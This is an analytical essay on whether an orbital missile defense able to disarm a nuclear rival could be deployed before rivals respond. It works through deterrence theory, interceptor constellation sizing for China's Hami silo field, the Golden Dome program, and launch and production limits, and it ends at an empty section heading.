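# Could an orbital missile defense be built faster than rivals can respond?

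## What a disarming orbital defense is and what it races against

An orbital missile defense is a network of satellites that detects ballistic missiles soon after launch and destroys them in flight. Its weapons, called space-based interceptors, are satellites that each carry a rocket and a homing vehicle that destroys a missile by colliding with it. No country has such a system in service. The United States began studying the idea in the early 1960s, took it furthest around 1990 with a design called Brilliant Pebbles, and returned to it in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the program now known as Golden Dome.

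A disarming orbital defense would leave a nuclear-armed rival with no retaliation it could count on, either by itself or combined with a first strike. Most proposals are far less ambitious and aim to stop a handful of missiles. A state might think it could build a disarming defense if AI let it design, manufacture and launch hardware much faster than anyone else. But its rivals would have time to react while the satellites went up. They could add missiles, redesign the ones they have, or prepare to attack the satellites, so the outcome depends on which side finishes first.

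### Why deterrence rests on striking second

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, so a country could own thousands of bombs and deter nobody if an enemy could destroy them all on the ground. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of this point. Deterrence therefore depends on a state's second-strike force, the weapons it expects to survive an attack and be able to use in reply.

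In his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) ranked among the most authoritative statements of American policy, President Kennedy set two conditions for the retaliatory force. Enough of it had to survive a first strike, and what survived had to penetrate the attacker's defenses. Accurate offensive missiles threaten the force's survival and missile defense threatens its ability to penetrate, so strategists worry most about the two together.

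For much of the Cold War, neither threat was serious. By the mid-1960s, Lieber and Press (2016) write, each superpower had so many weapons on such varied launchers that a disarming strike had become impossible. Defense looked no more promising. The US Air Force general Glenn Kent spent most of a year in the 1960s analyzing every available way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from fallout shelters to missile interceptors. His study concluded that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less money, according to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. The United States then shifted its policy toward protecting its own ability to strike back.

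That balance can change. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD* that better American weapons, a decaying Russian force and slow Chinese modernization had left the United States nearly able to disarm both countries. China has since built about 320 silos in three large fields, according to counts used in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026).

The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes the requirement for a second-strike force as sufficiency, meaning the force can inflict unacceptable retaliation whatever the adversary does first. It does not have to match the adversary's arsenal. This helps the side trying to keep its deterrent, since a few warheads getting through may be enough.

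### Three hundred missiles or the twenty that survive

Suppose a rival has 300 missiles with one warhead each. A defense working alone would face all 300, while one working after a first strike that destroyed 280 would face 20. The table shows how the same hardware would perform in each case, assuming that each missile has the same chance of being stopped and that failures are independent.

| Share of missiles stopped | Against 300 missiles | Against 20 survivors |
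|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 get through on average | 2 get through on average; 12% chance that none does |
| 99% | 3 get through on average; 5% chance that none does | 0.2 get through on average; 82% chance that none does |

The second case also requires less hardware. Firing two interceptors at every missile takes 600 within reach at the right moment in the first case and 40 in the second. These figures exclude the larger number of interceptors that would be elsewhere in their orbits.

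The second job is therefore far easier, but still hard. Even with only 20 missiles left, a 90% defense would probably let at least one through. The first strike also has to destroy 93% of the rival's force before it launches. If the rival fires on warning, while the attacking warheads are still in the air, the defense again faces close to 300 missiles. It is also generous to assume that interceptors fail independently, because a software fault or a successful deception could make many fail at once.

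The example also shows how disarming a rival differs from limiting damage. Stopping 270 of 300 missiles would save an enormous number of lives if war came, but 30 warheads would still arrive. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one warhead over a major US city could kill a million people. A leader who expected that would have plenty of reason to hold back, so the rival's deterrent would still work. The same study observes that a defense against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, while it affects the arms race immediately. It also notes that people may value a limited defense for other purposes, such as making a preventive or preemptive attack easier.

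### What can be hit, and when

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) runs its engines for a few minutes and coasts the rest of the way. According to the American Physical Society, a flight from North Korea to Boston covers about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes. The defender faces a different target in each part of the flight.

The boost phase, when the engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs and about three for American and Russian missiles that use solid propellant, according to Wright (2026) in *Space-based Missile Defense*. The exhaust plume is extremely bright, and the warheads and any decoys are still attached to the rocket, so one collision can stop them all. But an interceptor has to start close to the missile's path, and ships or aircraft can't get near enough to launch sites deep inside Russia or China without entering defended territory. That is the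 argument for putting interceptors in orbit. The plume gives only a rough position for the missile's body, and the missile is accelerating and may swerve, so the interceptor's homing vehicle needs powerful thrusters for the last few seconds.

Hitting the booster probably won't destroy the warhead, which can continue on a shorter path and explode wherever it comes down. Stein and colleagues call this the shortfall problem. To keep the warhead off friendly territory, the interceptor usually has to hit the booster several seconds, or several tens of seconds, before its engines would have stopped.

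The next interval is brief, and some companies call it the ascent phase. A missile with several warheads may carry them on a small maneuvering stage, known as a bus, which releases them one at a time toward separate targets. An interceptor that arrives late may hit the bus after it has released most of its warheads. In an example from Stein and colleagues, a Soviet SS-18 takes 600 seconds from launch to the release of its tenth and last warhead. An intercept at 595 seconds would be a technical success, but the bus would already have released nine warheads.

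The midcourse phase, the unpowered flight through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender time to track objects on predictable paths and perhaps to shoot more than once. The United States' only deployed defense of its mainland against ICBMs, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense in Alaska and California, works in this phase. But with no air to slow it down, a cheap, light decoy follows the same kind of path as a heavy warhead. Moving the interceptor into orbit doesn't make the two easier to tell apart, and Wright calls the problem unsolved for both ground and space interceptors.

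The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Interceptors have to be very close to whatever they protect, so a country would need batteries around every city and base it wanted to cover.

### The parts of an orbital architecture

Besides interceptors, the system needs infrared satellites to detect a launch, tracking sensors to determine where the missile is heading, and communication links to carry that information between satellites and to the ground. It also needs battle management, the software and commanders that determine whether the launch is an attack and assign an interceptor to it. Designers can divide this work in different ways. In the Brilliant Pebbles design, each interceptor satellite had its own sensors so that it would not depend on separate satellites to find the target.

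The release time is the time between a missile's launch and the firing of an interceptor at it. A 2003 American Physical Society study, which Stein and colleagues draw on, assumed that sensors would not detect a missile until it had climbed above the clouds, to about 7 km. A solid-propellant missile takes about 30 seconds to get there. The study allowed another 15 seconds to work out the missile's direction, for a release time of 45 seconds. If the missile burns for 180 seconds, the interceptor has 135 seconds to reach it.

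Better sensors and more automation could cut the release time. Stein and colleagues calculate one case with a 15-second release time, but note that this leaves almost no time for anyone to make a decision and that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch. The communication links are also a weak point, since Wright expects that local jamming could be highly disruptive.

Wright describes an interceptor satellite with three components. The kill vehicle, which homes in on the missile and collides with it, would have a mass of about 30 kg without propellant and tanks. A rocket booster propels the kill vehicle out of orbit toward the missile. A "lifejacket" supplies power and shelters the other two components until they are needed, then stays behind. Most of the interceptor's mass is propellant, because it has to change course greatly in a couple of minutes.

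### Routes that bypass the boost-phase layer

A rival's second-strike force may include weapons that don't give an orbital defense a boosting ICBM to shoot at. Bombers can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. Cruise missiles fly low in the atmosphere, and according to the Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense*, existing American defenses against ballistic warheads are ill-suited to stopping them. The American Physical Society also lists nuclear-armed underwater drones and short-range ballistic missiles fired from ships off the coast. Those missiles have a boost phase, but it is much shorter than an ICBM's and begins close to the target.

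An orbital layer can in principle reach ballistic missiles launched from submarines. But a submarine's commander chooses where to fire from, so the constellation has to cover oceans as well as known silo fields.

Fractional orbital bombardment means sending a warhead into orbit and bringing it down before it completes a full circuit, so that it can arrive from any direction. The American Physical Society lists it among the ways around ballistic missile defenses, and it would avoid radars and interceptors that face north. But the rocket still has to lift off, which Stein and colleagues count in favor of boost-phase interceptors, because they could engage Russia's new Sarmat missile before it turned toward the South Pole.

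Even a perfect boost-phase layer would leave Russia other ways to attack, so a state that wanted to disarm it would also need air defenses, a means of finding submarines, and some defense against underwater drones, all working at the same time as the satellites.

### Golden Dome as the live case

Executive Order 14186, which the Federal Register printed as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), calls for space-based interceptors that can hit missiles in their boost phase. It also calls for plans to defend the country against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and to defeat attacks both before and after launch. It commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability. Read literally, the order covers attacks of any size by Russia or China.

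The program's stated aims are narrower. Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes meant to kill the national leadership, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a system it designed to match the order, with a space layer that would handle about ten ICBMs launched almost together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports the office's estimate that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm that system. Participants in a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (2025) saw no political basis for trying to negate the Russian and Chinese deterrents.

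Some advocates want to go further. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues for combining offensive strike options with missile defense and abandoning mutual vulnerability. Supporters writing for the Atlantic Council say that cheaper launches, better manufacturing and AI have made a comprehensive defense far more feasible. A planner in Moscow or Beijing has to consider what the satellite network could become as well as what American officials say it is for.

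### The two clocks

Build time is the time from the decision to build the constellation until it can do its job. A disarming defense must work against the force the rival has when the constellation is ready, which may be larger or faster than the one it had at the start. Response time is the time from the rival's decision to react until it fields a measure that defeats the constellation.

The builder gets a head start, since the rival may take a while to notice the project and decide that it is serious. If B is the build time, D is that delay and R is the response time, the defense works for some period only if B is less than D + R, and the period lasts D + R − B. Suppose the build takes eight years, the rival decides to react after two, and its response takes five. The response is then ready a year before the constellation. If the build takes only four years, the builder gets three years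 in which the defense might work.

The rival has one advantage in this race. A disarming defense needs every essential part, so B depends on the slowest of them, whereas R depends on the rival's fastest adequate option because a single working measure is enough.

The first step is to determine the size of the constellation, because the build time depends on it. We can then use today's factories and rockets and the record of earlier programs to estimate the build time without advanced AI, and then ask how much AI could shorten it. The rival could respond with new missiles, redesigned missiles or attacks on satellites, each with its own response time, and D depends on what the rival can observe. With these estimates, we can compare the two sides, with AI available to both. Even if the comparison leaves a window, a leader would still have to be confident enough to risk cities on it, and the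 rival would have had years to consider a preventive strike before it opened.

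## How many interceptors a given attack requires

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it spends only a few minutes near any particular missile field. When a missile is launched, most of the constellation is out of reach, over an ocean or on the far side of the world. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach of the launch. (Some writers use the term for the inverse, the share within reach.) The size of the constellation is the absentee ratio multiplied by the number of interceptors the defender needs within reach.

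In 1990, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published a model for estimating the ratio that is simple enough to work through with a calculator. They wanted to show that Brilliant Pebbles could counter the Soviet Union's SS-18 missiles. Stein and colleagues have applied the same model to today's missiles.

### How far one interceptor can travel

An interceptor cannot leave its orbit until the release time has passed, and it must arrive before the missile's engines stop. If it flies at a constant speed in between, then:

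reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

If a missile burns for 190 seconds and an interceptor is fired 30 seconds after the missile's launch, the interceptor has 160 seconds to reach the missile before it burns out. At 4 km/s, the interceptor can travel 640 km in that time. The 4 km/s is the speed its rocket adds to the satellite's orbital motion, so the 640 km is measured from the point the satellite would have reached by staying in orbit.

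Analysts disagree about the release time. Stein and colleagues take the 30 seconds from Canavan, who argued in 2003 that newer infrared satellites would make it possible. Wright treats 45 seconds, the figure from the 2003 American Physical Society study, as the minimum and doubts that anyone should fire even then. Between 30 and 45 seconds the missile moves less than 10 km, so the defender learns little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has traveled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, so Wright also calculates cases with a 75-second release time, which gives the defender 30 seconds to decide.

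### From reach to the absentee ratio

If all the missiles launch from a single point, the useful interceptors are those inside a circle around that point with a radius equal to the reach. A real missile field has some width, so the model adds the field's radius, p, to the reach, making the useful area π × (reach + p)².

The satellites themselves spread over a band of the globe. If the defender cares about missiles no farther from the equator than latitude L, the orbits can leave out the polar regions, and the band's area is 4πR² × sin L, where R is the Earth's radius of 6,378 km. The latitude factor, sin L, equals 1 when the constellation has to cover the whole globe. Dividing the band by the circle gives:

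absentee ratio = 4R² × sin L ÷ (reach + p)²

The number of satellites required is inversely proportional to the square of each interceptor's reach, so halving the reach quadruples the constellation. Canavan and Teller reported that the approximation agrees with near-exact solutions to within 10 to 20%. The satellites bunch toward the northern and southern edges of the band, making coverage thicker there and thinner near the equator, but the approximation treats them as evenly spread.

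### China's Hami field, step by step

The Hami field in western China has 110 silos in about 800 square kilometers. Its radius is about 25 km at the widest point, and its northern edge is at 42.45°N. The US Defense Department expects the silos to hold solid-propellant missiles of the DF-31 family. Stein and colleagues have not seen footage of a full burn, so they estimated the 190-second burn time from similar missiles.

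With a 4 km/s interceptor and a 30-second release time, the calculation runs as follows:

- The reach is 4 × (190 − 30) = 640 km, or 665 km with the field's radius added.
- A circle of that radius covers 1.39 million square kilometers.
- The band between 42.45°N and 42.45°S covers 345 million.
- The absentee ratio is 345 ÷ 1.39, or about 248.
- One interceptor in reach for each of 110 missiles therefore takes about 27,300 in orbit.

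Stein and colleagues list a requirement of 27,319 interceptors in their table, or 22,985 if the release time is 15 seconds and 33,007 if it is 45 seconds. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation ever built, has about 10,500 satellites.

### Why a dense salvo sets the size

All 110 missiles at Hami rise through the same circle, so the same interceptors must stop them all, and the other 27,000 or so satellites cannot help. Missiles based more than twice the interceptors' reach apart face entirely different interceptors, while those somewhat closer together share only some of them. Countering a widely spread force therefore takes fewer interceptors per missile than countering a dense one.

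Spreading out the launch sites can greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed per missile. Canavan's *Space Based Interceptor Scaling* considers 1,000 missiles launched at once from across the former Soviet Union, treated as an area of 8,000 km by 1,500 km. With a boost phase of 300 seconds and interceptors flying at 6 km/s, the defense needs about 13,000 interceptors, or 13 per missile. If the missiles all launched from one point, the formula above would require about 60 per missile, assuming a 30-second release time. The rest of the gap between 13 and Hami's 248 comes from Hami's slower interceptor and shorter burn.

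Stein and colleagues size their constellation for a launch from Hami, the densest Chinese field, which also gives similar protection against a launch from any other single field. But the Yumen field, with 120 silos, is about 400 km from Hami, so the two circles overlap heavily. If both fields fired together, the same method would require a little over 40,000 satellites. The third field, near Yulin, is almost 1,000 km farther east, so largely different interceptors would cover it.

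The number of interceptors required depends on timing as well as distance. According to the American Physical Society study, orbital motion refills a gap in the constellation in about 200 seconds. If a defender could be sure that launches would come at least that far apart, it could treat each one as a separate single-missile attack. But a state that wants its retaliation to get through has a strong reason to launch its missiles together.

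### What extra reach costs in mass

Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites needed but, at the three speeds compared here, increase the constellation's total mass. An attack from Hami requires 27,319 interceptors at 4 km/s, 12,452 at 6 km/s and 7,094 at 8 km/s. A rocket has to carry the propellant it will burn later, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Using Wright's equations, Stein and colleagues estimate that the entire satellite would weigh 715 kg for 4 km/s, 1,835 kg for 6 km/s and 5,420 kg for 8 km/s. The three constellations would therefore weigh about 19,500, 22,800 and 38,400 tonnes.

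In March 2025, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a much lighter system called Brilliant Swarms, with 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, at a cost of about $25 billion. Wright calculated that the satellites would have to be heavier. To hit an accelerating missile, a kill vehicle must be able to change its velocity by about 2.5 km/s. The propellant and tanks for that bring a 30 kg kill vehicle to 95 kg, more than Booz Allen allowed for the complete satellite.

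The mass of the booster depends on how far apart the satellites are. Booz Allen described 2,000 satellites in groups of five, so that several could respond to a salvo. With the groups that far apart, each interceptor would have to cover about 950 km. Spacing the satellites evenly reduces that to about 500 km, but leaves much of the sky within reach of only one interceptor. The table gives Wright's satellite masses for a missile that burns for three minutes and takes another 30 seconds to release its warhead.

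| Arrangement of 2,000 satellites | Time to decide | Hit before engines stop | Hit before warhead release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five | 30 s | Out of reach | 10,900 kg |
| Groups of five | None | 19,900 kg | 2,620 kg |
| Evenly spaced | 30 s | 2,490 kg | 745 kg |
| Evenly spaced | None | 855 kg | 500 kg |

In the first case, an interceptor of any mass could not reach its target in time. Wright assumes that the booster accelerates at 15 g, and even if it sustained that for the 100 seconds available, the interceptor would cover only 735 km.

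Wright also considered a compromise, a 240 kg satellite. If no time is allowed for deciding whether to fire, 2,000 of these satellites, evenly spaced, would cover 23% of the sky at 45° latitude. He counts that as no defense at all, because a rival can track the satellites and launch through a gap. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites, which could engage only one missile at a time over most of the sky.

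### The official estimate and the physicists' estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published a $1.2 trillion missile defense design in May 2026. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes its assumptions. To take two shots at each of ten ICBMs, the space-based layer needs 20 interceptors within reach at all times. That takes 7,800 satellites, or 390 for each one in reach. They orbit at 300 to 500 km, where thin air drags them down in about five years, so the owner has to replace nearly 1,600 a year and buy about 30,000 over two decades. The satellites average $22 million each, and the layer costs $743 billion, about 60% of the design's 20-year cost.

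The number of interceptors required has grown with the threat. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports that the office had earlier relied on studies from 2004 and 2012 of systems with 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors. The American Physical Society notes that the 2012 study planned for a single missile. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the new estimate depends on assumptions about how many interceptors the program needs and of what type, which is a fair criticism of the price. Defense One (2026) reported that Gen. Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable.

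Stein and colleagues estimate a much lower price per satellite. They put the Hami constellation at $118 billion to deploy and $24 billion a year to sustain, assuming $1.3 million per interceptor, which they call a best case. At the CBO's average price, the initial constellation alone would cost about $600 billion. Launch accounts for less than 5% of the CBO's total, while Stein and colleagues estimate that each satellite costs more than twice as much to launch as to build.

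The American Physical Society's figures for solid-propellant missiles are by far the highest estimates of interceptors needed per missile. Its study considered North Korea's older Hwasong-15, a liquid-propellant missile that burns for 289 seconds, and the newer solid-propellant Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds.

| Estimate | Attack | Release time | Needed in reach | In orbit | Ratio |
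|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 110 missiles from Hami | 30 s | 110 | 27,319 | 248 |
| CBO | 10 ICBMs, two shots each | Not stated | 20 | 7,800 | 390 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-15s | 65 s | 10 | 4,000 | 400 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 45 s | 10 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 75 s | 10 | 36,000 | 3,600 |

Stein and colleagues infer from their own modeling that the CBO used a release time of about 15 seconds, which would help explain why its ratio is so much lower than the physicists' ratio for solid-propellant missiles.

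The physicists' method also requires more interceptors than the Canavan–Teller formula. With the inputs for a single Hwasong-18 and no decision time, the formula gives about 500 and the American Physical Society's method gives 1,600. One reason is that the formula leaves out the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. Another is that it puts one interceptor in reach on average, while the physicists' method guarantees at least one at every moment. The guarantee matters less in a case like Hami, because a circle that holds an average of 110 evenly spread interceptors will rarely hold far fewer. Acceleration time matters in both cases. The physicists also say that choosing orbits that concentrate satellites over the right latitudes might cut their totals by as much as half.

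### Three ways to need fewer satellites

One proposal from supporters of space-based defense is to fire sooner. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulated interceptors that leave orbit as soon as the defender identifies a threat and correct their course as tracking improves. Priedhorsky and Wells, who both worked on the American Physical Society study, conclude that this method could substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed.

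Wright argues instead that an interceptor fired too early wastes propellant on a poor guess about the meeting point and has to be heavier to compensate. They disagree largely because Priedhorsky and Wells assume a motor whose thrust the interceptor can vary widely in flight. Priedhorsky and Wells also leave reliable early detection for later work. That is a big omission, because detection through cloud takes up 30 of Wright's 45 seconds, and AI that sped up tracking and decisions would not remove that delay. If the whole scheme worked, cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the Hami constellation by 30%.

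Another option is to wait and intercept the missile in midcourse. Mike Griffin, formerly the Pentagon's technology chief, considers this the easiest kind of space-based defense to build, according to *Griffin* (Sherman, 2025). CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* found that 24 satellites intercepting in the boost phase would leave North Korea uncovered more than three-quarters of the time. In midcourse, the same 24 would always have at least one interceptor within reach of a missile flying from North Korea to Guam or the US West Coast. They would not fully cover missiles from Russia or China, which fly over the Arctic.

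Intercepting missiles in midcourse reduces the number of interceptors required, but decoys can cancel the reduction. *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), by two MIT physicists, estimates that midcourse interception from orbit allows about 15 minutes, compared with less than three in the boost phase. At 4 km/s, an interceptor could travel 3,600 km in that time. The formula is crude at such distances, but it gives about 13 interceptors in orbit for each missile for global coverage, or about 1,400 for Hami's 110 missiles. If each missile releases one warhead and 19 decoys that the defender cannot tell apart, the requirement rises twentyfold to about 28,000, roughly the same as the initial boost-phase estimate.

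Midcourse interception reduces the number of satellites needed only if the defender can tell warheads from decoys, or if the rival's decoys are few or poor. Orbital interceptors may make warheads harder to identify because, as Wright points out, striking early in midcourse leaves sensors less time to watch the objects than they have in a ground-based system.

Lasers would eliminate the interceptor's flight time, and one laser could destroy several missiles in turn. The American Physical Society cites a requirement for a 3-megawatt beam held on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds, with a range of about 600 km against liquid-propellant missiles and 300 km against solid-propellant ones. At 300 km, a laser would reach less than half as far as the Hami interceptor, so lasers would require fewer satellites only if each one destroyed several missiles. The most powerful laser on American destroyers today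 is a 60-kilowatt weapon that works at short range against soft targets such as rubber dinghies.

The study reports wide agreement that space-based or airborne lasers able to disable an ICBM in its boost phase will not be feasible within 15 years. It cites a 2020 source for this, so the 15-year estimate is a weak guide to what a crash program with advanced AI could do. The 50-fold gap in power is better evidence that a laser constellation is not an early option.

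### The assumptions that mislead most

Assuming that interceptors have more time to reach a missile reduces the estimated size of the constellation. Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds, the time until an SS-18 releases its last warhead. Stein and colleagues recalculated the SS-18's burn time from a Russian space launcher that uses the same two stages and got 245 to 264 seconds. With a 30-second release time, requiring interceptors to reach the missile by burnout instead of within 600 seconds makes the constellation about six or seven times as large.

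Stein and colleagues make a similar but smaller allowance for Russia's new Sarmat missile. They calculate that stopping the missiles from a field of 34 silos would take 2,646 interceptors if hits count up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missiles would have released many of their warheads. Requiring a hit before the engines stop raises the total to about 5,500.

Low estimates of mass have a similar effect on cost. Canavan assumes an interceptor with a dry mass of 4 kg, compared with 30 kg for Wright's kill vehicle. He finds that about 100 interceptors could cover the globe against a single slow-burning missile. He derives the number of satellites from geometry, but with Wright's kill vehicle each satellite would weigh many times the roughly 30 kg he expected.

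The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Hami example, using the same formula.

| Change to the Hami example | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|
| None | 27,300 |
| Interceptor flies at 6 km/s | 12,500 |
| Interceptor accelerates at 10 g, not instantly | 35,500 |
| Release time is 75 seconds, not 30 | 51,400 |
| Two shots at each missile | 54,600 |
| A first strike leaves only 20 missiles in the field | 5,000 |

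Slower acceleration, the later release and the second shot are all realistic for a 4 km/s interceptor, and together they bring the total to about 148,000. The rival can also shorten its boosters' burn time, to which the total is most sensitive. A 100-second burn would raise the original 27,300 interceptors to about 130,000.

A disarming defense practically requires a second shot at each missile. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of a kill, and failures are independent, one shot at each of Hami's missiles lets 11 through on average. Two shots let through about one, with a 33% chance that none gets through. A third shot raises that chance to 90% but increases the constellation to 82,000. Even Canavan, a leading advocate, found that stopping the last warheads takes the most effort. He calculated in *Average Deployments Versus Missile and Defender Parameters* that interceptors could efficiently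 remove about half the warheads in an attack by heavy missiles. The next 30% took twice the effort, and the 10% after that could require doubling the constellation.

The number of missiles left to launch therefore affects the size of the constellation more than any plausible improvement in the interceptor. If a first strike reliably left no more than 20 missiles in any one field, taking two shots at each would require about 10,000 satellites under Stein and colleagues' generous assumptions, roughly the size of Starlink. With slower interceptor acceleration and 30 seconds to decide after the earliest firing solution, it would require about 27,000.

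## How fast today's factories and rockets could fill the orbits

Stein and colleagues estimate that taking one shot at each of Hami's 110 missiles would require about 27,000 interceptors. The less generous estimate for the 20 missiles that survive a first strike is about the same. At roughly 0.75 tonnes each, that many interceptors would weigh about 20,000 tonnes.

That is nearly three times everything SpaceX had put into orbit by the end of March 2026, which was about 7,400 tonnes according to its share-sale prospectus. SpaceX has carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide each year since 2023, so all other rockets combined, including China's, lift at most a quarter as much.

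### Seven years of Falcon 9 launches

Nearly all of that mass goes up on the Falcon 9, which can take about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit while still recovering its booster. The calculation is short:

- A load of 17.5 tonnes is about 23 interceptors.
- Launching 20,000 tonnes takes about 1,150 loads.
- SpaceX flew 78 launches in the first half of 2026, according to figures that The Primer Desk took from the company's quarterly report. That is a rate of 156 a year.
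- At that rate, 1,150 loads take a little over seven years.

This assumes that every rocket is full and carries only interceptors. In practice, the 78 launches carried 1,040 tonnes, or about 13 tonnes each, and at that rate the job would take almost ten years. The launch pace also varies. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 Starlink mission*, reports that SpaceX went more than three weeks in September and October without a Falcon 9 launch for Starlink, its internet constellation.

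Giving every rocket to interceptors would also displace other US missions. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the country's 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five of its crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. If the government took over only the 61 of 78 launches that SpaceX makes for itself, filling the constellation would take more than nine years.

### Why slow building never finishes

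These figures leave out replacement. With a life of about five years, the first satellites would start to fall before the last ones went up. Once a constellation is as old as its satellites, each year's launches only make up for the launches of five years earlier. It therefore has a maximum size:

largest constellation = satellites added per year × lifetime in years

At today's launch rate, 156 full Falcon 9 loads a year, the United States could add about 3,600 interceptors annually. Because each interceptor lasts five years, the constellation would stop growing at 18,000, two-thirds of the required 27,000. Maintaining 27,000 would mean launching 5,400 a year, or about 230 Falcon 9 loads, almost 50% more than SpaceX flies now.

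The table applies the same arithmetic to two other constellations from the Hami example, assuming 0.75 tonnes per satellite and 100 tonnes per flight for Starship, SpaceX's newer and much larger rocket.

| Interceptors in orbit | Total mass | Falcon 9 loads to fill | Falcon 9 loads a year to maintain | Starship flights a year to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (two shots at 20 survivors, generous assumptions) | 7,500 t | 430 | 86 | 15 |
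| 27,000 | 20,000 t | 1,150 | 230 | 40 |
| 148,000 (two shots at all 110 missiles, slower interceptor, later release) | 111,000 t | 6,300 | 1,270 | 220 |

Only the smallest of these is within reach of today's Falcon 9 fleet, which could fill it in just under three years.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every satellite works for exactly five years. If a fifth of the satellites in orbit failed each year from the start, the constellation would approach its limit more slowly. After five years of launching 3,600 a year, it would have about 11,400 interceptors instead of 18,000.

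Refueling the satellites in orbit would help them last longer against drag, but Stein and colleagues point out that it would take thousands of dockings, a refueling port on every interceptor and a fleet of tankers, and that other components would still wear out. Higher orbits have less drag, but they put the interceptors farther from a boosting missile.

Building the constellation faster means fewer interceptors expire before it is complete, but it requires more launches per year. Filling it in three years takes 9,000 interceptors a year, or nearly 390 Falcon 9 launches annually. A state that managed this could stop launching and still have about two years at full strength before the oldest satellites expired. That might be enough for a leader who wanted a brief advantage, but lasting protection would require launching replacements.

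### Starship's payload and its flight rate

Starship could remove the launch limit. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes to orbit with both stages reusable, so about 200 flights could launch all 27,000 interceptors.

Starship is still a test vehicle. It first reached orbit in late September 2026, on its 14th flight, carrying 26 satellites (TechSpot, *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space*, 2026). SpaceX expects a flight to carry up to 60 eventually. The previous flight was on July 24 (Boyle, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*, 2026) and the next was on November 13, so recent flights have been about eight weeks apart. At that rate, even with full 100-tonne loads, Starship would deliver only about 650 tonnes a year, and launching the constellation would take 30 years.

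On the November flight, SpaceX caught the upper stage at the launch tower for the first time, but a low-fuel alarm sent the booster into the sea. SpaceX has not yet shown that it can refly either stage quickly (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). Elon Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030. At that rate, the 200 flights would take about a week.

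Starship could therefore take anywhere from a week to 30 years to fill the constellation, depending on whether one accepts Musk's target or extrapolates from the test program. Neither is a good forecast. Filling the constellation in three years would take about 70 full flights a year, which is far below Musk's target and less than half the number SpaceX now flies with its Falcon rockets. But the Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and didn't reach such a rate until the 2020s, and Starship delays topped the list of risks in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

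SpaceX's prospectus also describes using Starship to put data centers in orbit, which would require about a million tonnes of launches a year. Stein and colleagues assumed that such projects would take up most of Starship's capacity and based their costs on the Falcon 9. But if SpaceX achieved even 2% of that tonnage, a government with first claim on it could launch all 27,000 interceptors in a year, and the limit would then be the supply of interceptors.

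### Starlink satellites as a production benchmark

According to Defense News, the Congressional Budget Office found in 2025 that launch prices for orbital missile defense constellations had fallen by 90% since the early 2000s. For the older designs the office reviewed, launch dropped from about 40% of the 20-year cost to less than 10%.

Starlink is the best evidence of how fast anyone can build satellites. SpaceX launched its 50th Starlink mission of 2026 on May 30, an average of one every three days, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches 50th Starlink mission of 2026* (2026). That mission carried 24 satellites, and another that month carried 29, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s sunrise Starlink launch adds 29 satellites to low Earth orbit megaconstellation* (2026). At that rate, SpaceX was launching, and presumably building, about 3,000 to 3,500 satellites a year.

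The output-times-lifetime rule applies to factories as well as rockets. A production line the size of Starlink's, making interceptors that last five years, could maintain 15,000 to 17,500 of them. Maintaining 27,000 would require 5,400 a year, at least one and a half times the number of satellites now added to Starlink each year. SpaceX wants 100,000 next-generation Starlinks, and if those also last five years, it will have to build 20,000 a year.

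### Why an interceptor is harder to build

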